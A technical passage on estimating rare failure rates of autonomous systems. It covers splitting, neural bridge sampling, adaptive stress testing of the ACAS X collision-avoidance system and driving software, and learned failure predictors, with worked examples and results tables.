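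Norden and colleagues then combined splitting with importance sampling. They trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the proposal distribution. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns normal random numbers into draws from a more complicated distribution. The variance of their estimate was about 100 times lower than that of direct Monte Carlo, even after they gave direct Monte Carlo as many extra runs as the splitting stage had used.

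The failures fell into four clusters, which combined bright sun or rain with a small or large speed difference between vehicles. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made too little allowance for this uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Engineers testing either component alone would not have found the problem. The simulator did not include radar, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

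### Neural bridge sampling

In step 5 the changes are random, so many of them point away from failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, also use the gradient of the score, which tells the algorithm which small changes to the parameters would bring the run closer to failure. A hard threshold makes no use of gradients, because a run is simply on one side of it or the other, so they replaced it with a gradual penalty. Stage $k$ samples runs in proportion to

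$$\rho_k(x) = p_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(f(x)-\gamma,\,0)\big).$$

A failing run keeps its ordinary density, and any other run becomes less likely the further it is from failure. This penalty, $\beta_k$, starts at zero and rises with each stage. The algorithm perturbs a run by moving it through parameter space like a ball that gets a random push while the gradient pulls it towards failure.

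Let $Z_k$ be the integral of $\rho_k$. The failure rate is the product of the ratios $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$, times the share of the final runs that fail. The algorithm estimates each ratio from the runs of both stages:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k(X)/\rho_{k-1}(X)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(X)/\rho_k(X)}\big]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over runs from stage $k$. This "bridge" estimate is accurate when neighbouring stages overlap. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage that reshapes the runs into something close to a standard normal distribution. The reshaping also makes it easier for the perturbed runs to move around.

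They tested the method on five control systems. In each test, every method got the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 101,000. The table gives the typical error over ten trials, as a share of the true rate.

| System | Failures per million runs | Direct Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Gradual penalty, no flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar controller | 16 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
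| Rocket, stronger thrusters | 23 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket, weaker thrusters | 240 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent, AttentionAgent | 25 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent, WorldModel | 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The shape of the failure region seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Ordinary splitting does well on the rocket landing problem, where 100 random numbers describe the gusty wind. MountainCar, in which a small car has to get up a hill, has only two parameters, the starting position and speed. But its failures lie in a thin, curved region, and perturbed copies easily fall outside it, so ordinary splitting gains nothing over direct Monte Carlo. It even looks worse, though this is probably luck, because a direct test of 101,000 runs contains 1.6 failures on average, which implies a typical error of 79%.

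The MountainCar controller came with a mathematical proof that it earns a reward above 90 from any starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller fell short of that reward 16 times per million runs.

The racing agents show why a tester might want this precision. Their average rewards are almost the same, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgent has a disastrous run, with a reward below 150, about 2.6 times as often as the other agent. Sinha and colleagues could not get gradients from the racing simulator, so they estimated them with a Gaussian process fitted to earlier runs.

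### Restarting runs partway through

When randomness enters at every time step, the tester can copy a run partway through and simulate the rest with new randomness. Innes and Ramamoorthy did this in their lane-change tests, starting with 250 four-second runs and scoring each by its robustness to one of the four traffic rules. At each stage they discarded the 25 safest runs. To replace each one, they copied a survivor up to the moment its score first fell below the threshold, then simulated the rest with new errors in the car's object detector. Their program stores the partial scores, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each copy.

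The results are in violations per 100,000 runs, from five repetitions of each method.

| Rule | Reference, 100,000 direct runs | 250 direct runs | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 910 | 1,200 ± 400 | 0.7 ± 2.1 | 880 ± 620 |
| Not driving too slowly | 360 | 0 | practically 0 | 470 ± 340 |
| No unnecessary braking | 200 | 0 | practically 0 | 150 ± 210 |
| Not passing faster traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 35 ± 180 |

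Splitting's estimates were within about 30% of the reference for three rules. For the rule with the rarest violations, its estimate was seven times too high, with a reported spread five times the estimate, but no other method gave an estimate above zero. The cross-entropy method, which fitted a neural-network proposal, produced more violations of one rule as it learned, while its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that it had settled on a small set of unlikely failures.

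The comparison with 250 direct runs makes splitting look better than it is, because each stage adds 25 partial runs. The algorithm discards a tenth of the runs at each stage, so it needs about 45 stages to reach the safe-distance rate, or 1,100 partial runs on top of the first 250. Even then, its estimates for that rule had a larger spread than those from the 250 direct runs. Splitting does have an advantage for the rarest rule, which it reaches with about 2,600 full and partial runs. A direct test of that size would have only about a one-in-eight chance of producing a violation.

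The method was also sensitive to how many runs it discarded. When it discarded too few or too many, all the runs sometimes ended up with the same score, so the algorithm had no basis for choosing which to discard next. Copies can tie when they share the moment that set their score and nothing worse happens afterwards.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated wireless network, which fails if delays stay above 100 milliseconds for five seconds. The four stages were fixed in advance to match how such a failure develops, from early congestion to missing the recovery deadline. The computing budget allowed about 4,167 direct runs, so the smallest non-zero estimate they could give was 2.4 in 10,000. With four stages of at least 100 attempts each, splitting can return estimates as low as 1 in 100 million.

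An estimate that small can still be inaccurate. López and Azarbahram let a stage end once 20 attempts have succeeded, and their formulas show that this makes each stage's estimate up to 5% too high on average. If all four stages ended this way, the result would be up to about 20% too high, with a relative error of around 45%. They also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model, a generative neural network, trained on 20,000 simulated runs, and got similar failure rates. This could help engineers who have recordings of a system but no simulator. But such recordings usually contain few near-failures, and the estimate depends on the model continuing those correctly.

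### The price of having no proposal

Splitting doesn't need a family of proposal distributions, and irrelevant parameters affect it little. Adding 404 irrelevant parameters to the single-input system could make cross-entropy take thousands of times as much computation, but it wouldn't affect splitting's thresholds or the share of changes that survive. When the failure region is simple, though, a good proposal distribution needs fewer runs. With the single input, splitting needs at least 17,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 3,450 for cross-entropy.

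Splitting needs a score that falls steadily as a run approaches failure. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* points out that the standard algorithm assumes the region below each threshold gradually takes on the shape of the failure region. O'Kelly and colleagues' time-to-collision score would break this assumption if a tester counted every crash as a failure, because a rear-end crash scores higher than a sideswipe at the same closing speed. As the threshold falls, the algorithm would discard rear-end crashes as the safer runs and replace them with copies of runs heading for a sideswipe.

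A score that gives no warning of a failure is just as bad. Suppose the system also fails whenever a second standard normal input exceeds 3.5, and the score doesn't change until that happens. These failures occur in 23 of every 100,000 runs, seven times as often as the other kind, but a first batch of 1,000 runs has a 79% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the copies move towards the other kind of failure. Most tests will therefore give an estimate several times too low. A test that catches one of these failures in its first batch will give an estimate about four times too high.

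Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that splitting can underestimate a failure rate without any sign in the results. The cross-entropy method has the same weakness because it follows the same score while it learns. In this example, about 13,000 direct runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the hidden failures.

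## Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling and splitting generate failures to estimate how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system under test fail, without estimating how often it fails. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X during its development. The search favours likely failures because some failure can almost always be found. In a driving simulation, for example, an oncoming car could swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A crash that needs only slightly unusual behaviour from other drivers is more useful to engineers because it will happen more often.

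Written as an optimisation problem, the task is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E,$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulator and $E$ is the set of failed states. The product is the probability density of the whole sequence under the operating distribution.

### An opponent and its reward

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of decisions. An agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent here is an opponent that controls the surroundings, whereas usually it would be the car or the aircraft. At each step it picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's command, and the system under test responds as it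 would in use. Corso, Kim and colleagues also used an opponent, but theirs tries to reproduce failures in their natural proportions, while the one in adaptive stress testing looks for the single best sequence of disturbances.

The opponent's reward has three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the opponent receives a bonus $R_E$.
- If the run ends without a failure, the opponent loses the miss distance $d$, which measures how far the run was from failing.
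- At every earlier step, the opponent receives $\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)$, the log-likelihood of the disturbance it chose.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the total of the third part ranks sequences by probability density. Suppose a drone meets one gust per second for three seconds, each gust is a standard normal draw, and the drone leaves its course if the gusts add up to 3 or more.

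| Gusts | Failure? | Sum of log-likelihoods | Density of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | −4.26 | 0.0142 |
| 2, 1, 0 | yes | −5.26 | 0.0052 |
| 3, 0, 0 | yes | −7.26 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no | −3.13 | 0.0436 |

Three moderate gusts are 20 times as likely as one violent gust followed by calm, and they get the highest reward among the failures.

Without the bonus, a safe sequence can score higher than every failure. The gusts in the last row are more likely than any failing sequence, and they fall 1.5 short of failure. If the reward subtracted only half of that distance and had no bonus, this sequence would score −3.88 and beat the best failure. A bonus of 10 raises the best failure's score to 5.74. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect by giving failures a reward of zero and subtracting a large constant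 from the reward of every run that ends without a failure.

### Searching over random seeds

Many simulators don't let a tester read their state or set a particular disturbance. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software that hid its state, so they controlled only the seeds, the numbers that determine which "random" values the simulator's random number generator produces. The same starting point and list of seeds always produce the same run. The list of seeds used so far can therefore stand in for the hidden state, and the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

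To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible choices and spends more time on the promising branches. Each run goes through these steps:

1. Starting from the root of the tree, decide whether to try a new random seed or reuse an old one. A point that the search has visited $N$ times may have about $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds.
2. When reusing, pick the seed with the highest value of
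$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$
where $Q$ is the average reward of past runs through that seed, $n$ is the number of those runs, and $c$ sets how much the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, add it, then finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the run's reward and update $Q$ for each seed along the way.

The program keeps the best complete run it has found, because that run often comes from the random part and the tree doesn't record it.

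Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, which allows about 320 different first seeds in 2,000 runs, or six runs per seed on average. Consecutive seeds, such as 50 and 51, may produce completely different gusts, so the search cannot make a promising gust slightly weaker. It can only draw more gusts and keep the best, so the path it returns approximates the most likely failure.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

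Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for pairs of aircraft from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model and searched each with 2,000 runs. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The opponent controlled how the pilots flew without an advisory, and their speed and turns during one. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. For the other 82, it is unknown whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed one.

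Lee and colleagues sorted the 18 cases by hand and describe several kinds, some of which overlap:

- The aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. A pilot whom ACAS X has told to climb then starts climbing from below the other aircraft, and a later reversal comes too late.
- One aircraft turns fast, about 1.5 times the standard rate in one example, while the other descends fast. The turn shortens the time that ACAS X has to act.
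- A pilot first manoeuvres against the advisory and only then obeys. ACAS X resolves most such cases, and a near collision usually takes a very aggressive manoeuvre.
- Two aircraft approach each other in level flight at different altitudes, and one suddenly accelerates towards the other as they are about to pass.

Pilots rarely manoeuvre this suddenly. Lee and colleagues think they do so even less often than the encounter model implies, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in these cases, but it would then also alert more often in ordinary flight.

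A search of encounters between three aircraft was more useful. It found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions, including some in which ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same instruction. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, one climbing while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so none moves out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

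Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and direct sampling the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while direct sampling found none at any of the time limits. ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000 on the Lincoln Laboratory model, and at that rate 2,000 random runs from each of 100 starting positions would produce about 35. So either direct sampling completed far fewer runs than that, or near collisions were much rarer in this simulator, where both aircraft carry ACAS X, the sensors are perfect and pilots always obey eventually. The comparison shows that tree search finds failures faster here, but not how much faster, because direct sampling found none.

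### Differential stress testing

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for cases where a new system does worse than the one it would replace. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds. The opponent earns the bonus when the new system fails and loses the same amount when the old one fails. Its reward also subtracts the new system's miss distance, adds the old system's, and adds the log-likelihoods from both simulators. The two copies draw the same disturbances until the systems respond differently, after which the same seed can produce a different disturbance in each copy.

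The reward no longer ranks the cases by likelihood alone, because it also grows with the old system's miss distance. If the simulator measures distance in feet and the reward uses it unscaled, a case in which the old system keeps the aircraft 100 feet farther apart gets a higher reward than one that is $e^{99}$ times as likely.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for near collisions that happen with ACAS X and not with TCAS, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in such a near collision, and they came from 10 starting positions. When they swapped the systems and searched for cases where only TCAS fails, they found 39 paths from 22 starting positions. They point out that this is 39% more paths, in line with direct simulations that found ACAS X safer. Counts of starting positions are better evidence than counts of paths, because the ten paths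 from one position can be nearly the same encounter. If the positions were independent random trials, a split of 22 to 10 would be about two standard errors from an even one. The split is still indirect evidence about safety, because the number of failures a search finds also depends on how easy they are to find.

The individual cases were more informative than the counts. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but is a disadvantage when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one case, both aircraft approached each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised them to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In another case, where TCAS did worse, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same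 altitude. TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed, then reversed them, and because the pilots responded late, the aircraft crossed twice more before the near collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers and write that the results contributed to the certification case. RTCA, which sets standards for such equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The failure rates in the certification case came from large simulations of ordinary encounters, and the stress tests showed what the remaining failures looked like.

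### From aircraft to cars

The same method can test a car if the opponent controls pedestrians and sensor errors instead of pilots. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simple driving program as it approached a pedestrian crossing. The program follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as if they were that vehicle, and ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb.

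One study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the simulator's state and outputs a distribution over disturbances. The network needs access to the state, but it can adjust a disturbance gradually, which a search over seeds cannot do. In the study's measure, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Starting position | Tree search, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Neural network, simulator steps | Neural network, reward |
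|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the car's lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that the neural network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search needed. That is true of two rows, but in the middle row it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are the average steps per search over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single search took 4.9 million steps on average in the first row, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the neural network needed about a sixth as many steps in the first row, 43 times as many in the second and a sixteenth as many in the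 third.

The rewards should also be interpreted with some caution. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is a disturbance's distance from its average in standard deviations. In the drone example, this gives −2.08 for gusts of 1, 1, 1 and −1.39 for gusts of 3, 0, 0, so the second sequence scores higher even though it is 20 times less likely. This reward also penalises small errors heavily. Tree search draws every sensor error at random and cannot bring them all to zero, which accounts for much of its lower score.

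In the first and last rows, the pedestrian walks into the car, so engineers have nothing to fix. In the middle row, the car is at fault because it doesn't react to someone walking towards the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

The reward also requires a probability for everything the opponent does. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that this may be infeasible when several drivers react to one another and choose between manoeuvres such as braking and changing lanes. They replaced the likelihood with a classifier trained on states that people had labelled dangerous or safe. In one of their highway scenarios, the median share of time steps that violated driving-safety rules was 32%, compared with 21% for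 a search that used only the distance to the car ahead. However, the reward no longer includes a likelihood to keep the failures realistic.

Detailed simulators are slow, and a neural network may need tens of thousands of steps to find a failure. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search for a failure in a fast, simplified simulator. They then train the opponent in the detailed simulator, starting near the end of the run that failed. Once the opponent can cause a failure from there, they move the starting point earlier and repeat, working back towards the beginning. If five moves in a row produce no failure, they discard the original failure as a product of the simplified simulator.

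| What the cheap simulator simplified | Steps in the cheap simulator | Steps in the detailed simulator | Steps when searching the detailed simulator directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Basic sensors in place of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

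Koren and colleagues also found a failure in NVIDIA's DriveSim, a commercial simulator, with 4,060 steps in 10 hours. At nine seconds a step, the 44,800 steps of a direct search would take about 110 hours. The test used the same simple driving program, so it shows that the search can run on an industrial simulator but gives little evidence about industrial driving software. The method can steer the search away from failures that exist only in the detailed simulator. They accept this because they want to find a likely, instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could make an estimate of the total failure probability far too low.

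### Why the result is not a failure rate

Lee and colleagues give a probability density of $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for one of the altitude-crossing cases. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* against reading such a density as a failure rate, which here would be less than one failure in 100 million billion encounters.

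A density is a probability per unit of the quantity it describes, and the density of a run is the product of the densities at each step. Even an ordinary 50-step run with one standard normal disturbance at each step typically has a density of about $10^{-31}$. Measuring the disturbance in feet instead of metres would divide the density of any such run by about $6\times10^{25}$ without changing how often the failure happens.

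Even comparing failures by their density is unreliable when the runs have different lengths. Each additional step with zero disturbance multiplies the density by about 0.4 if the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, but by about 4 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Lee and colleagues suggest using the density as a relative measure of how likely an encounter is. This works for ranking two sequences of the same length in the same units, but Lipkis and Agogino point out that it leaves out the similar sequences around each one.

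That omission can change which failure matters most. Suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails when the input is above 4 or in the narrow band between −3.501 and −3.5. The density at −3.5 is 6.5 times the density at 4, so a perfect search for the most likely single failure would return the one in the band. But failures above 4 happen 36 times as often, in about 32 of every million draws, compared with less than 1 in a million for the band.

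Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer write that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the true optimum. It applies to each failure sequence separately and doesn't limit their total likelihood, because any number of sequences can be almost as likely. More computing time doesn't help either, as Lipkis and Agogino observe that with enough training, the top results all become slight variations of the same failure.

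### Turning a failure path into a failure rate

A failure path does reveal where to sample. In the earlier single-input example, a proposal centred on 4, the likeliest failure, needed 450 runs instead of 3 million. Lipkis and Agogino do the same with a whole sequence. They take the path $x^*$ that the search found and, for disturbances that average zero, draw each step from

$$q(x_t) = \epsilon\,p(x_t) + (1-\epsilon)\,p(x_t - x^*_t).$$

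The disturbance is ordinary with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the simulator adds the corresponding step of the failure path. Importance weights correct the failure count. If the search has found several paths, the tester picks one at random for each run and computes the weight from the average density of all the proposals.

Mixing in ordinary disturbances limits the weight of each step to $1/\epsilon$, but the weight of a run is the product of its step weights. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and 50 steps, it could in theory reach $10^{50}$. Choosing between the ordinary and shifted distributions once per run would keep it to at most 10. Lipkis and Agogino note that the estimate tends to be too low, because the runs stay close to the failure the search found. They recommend a separate batch of ordinary runs to put an upper bound on the total failure probability.

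Lipkis and Agogino's next version, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), avoids weights. It uses the path from adaptive stress testing to start a Markov chain Monte Carlo search near the likely failures. The chain then makes the small random changes that multilevel splitting also relies on. A chain that starts far from the likely failures can take a long time to reach them, and one that starts from a safe run may never do so.

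The chain produces failures in realistic proportions, which is useful for studying them but doesn't show how common they are overall. To find that, Lipkis and Agogino use a gradual penalty like the one in neural bridge sampling:

$$q_\theta(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\, d(x)}{\ln\theta}\right)p(x), \qquad 0<\theta<1,$$

where $d(x)$ is the closest the run came to failure and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1, the penalty on runs that don't fail grows from zero without limit. The logarithm of the failure rate $p$ is the total change along the way:

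$$\ln p = -\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\frac{\beta\, d(X)}{\theta(\ln\theta)^2}\right]d\theta.$$

They tested it on a drone that flies for five seconds while random disturbances, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, change its altitude once a second. The drone fails if it ends up more than 15 metres too low. The true failure rate is $9.9\times10^{-12}$, so direct Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure. With 100,000 search episodes and 10 million sampling runs, the method estimated $8.6\times10^{-12}$. The standard error was a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so the estimate was closer to the true rate than would usually be expected. Over 1,000 repetitions, the logarithm of the estimate was on average 0.7 standard errors too high, which at this run's precision makes the typical estimate about 50% too high.

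The example is hard for direct Monte Carlo but easy for importance sampling. The most likely failure path is a drop of 3 metres at every step, and a proposal centred exactly on it would reach 10% relative error in about 800 runs. The new method is more likely to be worthwhile when the search finds that path only roughly, or when the failure region has an awkward shape.

Lipkis and Agogino's other example has such a region. A drone hovers at the centre of a square, and a sign error leaves strips along the diagonals where its controller makes no correction. Tests along each axis would not necessarily reveal the bug, and 10 million ordinary runs produced no failures. A neural-network opponent found the diagonals in about 10,000 runs, without access to the controller's code.

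### A commercial truck planner

Most of these tests used simple driving programs or toy problems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics tested a commercial planner, the part of the software that decides how a truck drives. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance, reaching 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution to represent the worst performance a safety specification would allow.

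One study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a diffusion model to generate sequences of sensor errors. The method starts with 500 random sequences, simulates each, and scores it by how close a truck came to another vehicle. It keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains the model on them, draws new sequences, and repeats. This resembles the cross-entropy method, but with a neural network instead of a normal distribution.

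| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-likelihood of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision put the failure rate in this scenario below 0.15% with about 95% confidence. Both percentages are far higher, and neither is a failure rate. Under the same errors, a standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of its runs.

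Finding a collision with adaptive stress testing cost about 1 cent of computing during training, against 65 cents for the diffusion method. But the diffusion method's collisions were much more likely, with errors about as probable as those in ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, so on this measure it did worse at its own task. The opponent had converged on one pattern of errors (a problem called mode collapse), including a push to the right that the collision didn't need. The result also depended heavily on tuning. In a tuning test, 96% of runs ended in a collision with a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 3% did with 0.001.

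The diffusion method's 300 runs contained nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

A list of sensor errors doesn't explain why the truck crashed, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns with principal component analysis. This technique finds the few directions in which data vary most, so that a few numbers can describe each item. They applied it to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, each a sequence of position errors over time. The components were largest just before the collision, which suggests that the truck is most sensitive to errors then. Sideways errors followed a consistent pattern, but errors along the road varied much more, and three components captured only 40%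 of their variation.

They then grouped the components into three clusters and converted the centre of each back into a sequence of errors, called an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario they tried. An engineer can study three sequences more easily than 300, but because of the mode collapse, the three may be variations of one collision. Warner and colleagues did not run the analysis on the diffusion method's collisions, which were more varied and more likely.

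## Learned failure predictors

A learned failure predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that takes the conditions at the start of a run and outputs the probability that the system under test will fail. Evaluating the model takes almost no compute compared with a simulation, so a tester can check millions of starting conditions and simulate only the ones it rates likely to cause failure. Uesato and colleagues built such predictors in 2018 for two reinforcement-learning agents that almost never failed.

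### Training on weaker agents

A failure predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, but the finished humanoid agent falls so rarely that a test as long as its whole training would produce only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. This method, which they call the continuation approach, needs no extra simulation because a reinforcement-learning agent produces these episodes while it trains.

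1. During training, record each episode's starting condition and whether the agent failed. Also record how far training had got and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the agent's actions.
2. Discard the early episodes, in which the agent fails very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for a driving agent.
3. Train a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the noise.
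4. Set the last two inputs to the values for the finished agent, and use the output as its predicted failure probability.

Suppose an agent's chance of failing is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by a number for how weak the agent is. If earlier versions of the agent fail 100 times as often as the finished one, the network can learn which conditions are difficult from one hundredth as many episodes. It will estimate the finished agent's weakness badly, because the data contain hardly any of that agent's failures. This doesn't matter, since the weakness number affects neither the ranking of starting conditions nor, as the next method shows, the estimated failure rate.

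### From predictions to a failure rate

Uesato and colleagues searched for a failure by drawing 10,000 starting poses from the operating distribution, simulating only the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeating this until the agent fell. For the driving agent, they drew 1,000 race tracks at a time. Drawing a fresh batch each time keeps the search from repeatedly simulating one condition whose failure probability the predictor overestimates.

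To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictor $\hat h(x)$ to build a proposal distribution through rejection sampling:

1. Draw a starting condition $x$ from the operating distribution.
2. Accept it with probability $\sqrt{\hat h(x)}$. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{\hat h(x)}$ to a running total.
4. After $N$ runs, divide the total by $N$ and multiply by $Z$, the average of $\sqrt{\hat h}$ over a very large number of ordinary draws.

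The importance weight of a run is $Z/\sqrt{\hat h(x)}$. Only step 3 needs a simulation. The tester needs a way to draw from the operating distribution but not a formula for it, which suits the humanoid because its operating distribution is a collection of 60 million stored poses. If the predictor is too high by the same factor everywhere, the estimate doesn't change, because $Z$ rises by the same factor that $1/\sqrt{\hat h(x)}$ falls.

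### Why the proposal uses a square root

The tester controls the starting condition $x$ but not the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. Let $h(x)$ be the true probability of failure from $x$. The error of an importance-sampling estimate depends on the average squared weight of its failures:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\big] = \int \frac{p_0(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

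The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit on this quantity:

$$\left(\int p_0\sqrt{h}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{p_0\sqrt{h}}{\sqrt{q}}\,\sqrt{q}\,dx\right)^2 \le \int\frac{p_0^2\,h}{q}\,dx\;\int q\,dx.$$

The last integral is 1, because $q$ is a probability density. The left side doesn't contain $q$, so no proposal can do better than that value. The two sides are equal only when $p_0\sqrt h/\sqrt q$ is proportional to $\sqrt q$, which means that the best proposal is

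$$q(x) \propto p_0(x)\sqrt{h(x)}.$$

If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, $h$ is always 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the best proposal is the zero-variance one. If failure does not depend on the starting condition, $h$ equals $p$ everywhere and the best proposal is the operating distribution, so even a perfect predictor saves no runs.

Most systems lie in between. Suppose a humanoid starts in a pose of type A once in 10,000 runs and always falls from it. It starts in a pose of type B once in 100 runs and falls from it 1% of the time. Each type contributes 1 fall per 10,000 runs. A proposal in proportion to $h$ samples the two types equally often and needs about 4,950 runs for a relative error of 10%. The square-root proposal samples type B ten times as often as type A and needs about 2,900, while direct Monte Carlo needs 500,000. Type B needs more runs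 because its outcome is uncertain, and measuring a 1% chance takes many runs.

Uesato and colleagues let the tester use an exponent other than one half. They suggest a larger one if the predictor overestimates failure probabilities and a smaller one if it underestimates them.

### Results from 2018

The driving agent raced a car in TORCS, a driving simulator. Twelve numbers set the shape of the track, and a run failed if the car hit a wall. The search results below are medians over five agents, and the estimation results are the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

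| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Rate estimate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rate estimate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the median humanoid, the search needed 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing but was only about 61 times faster, including the time to train the predictor. Training took 70 minutes and finding a failure took another 6, compared with 77 hours of random testing. In the driving test, the search was 27 times faster.

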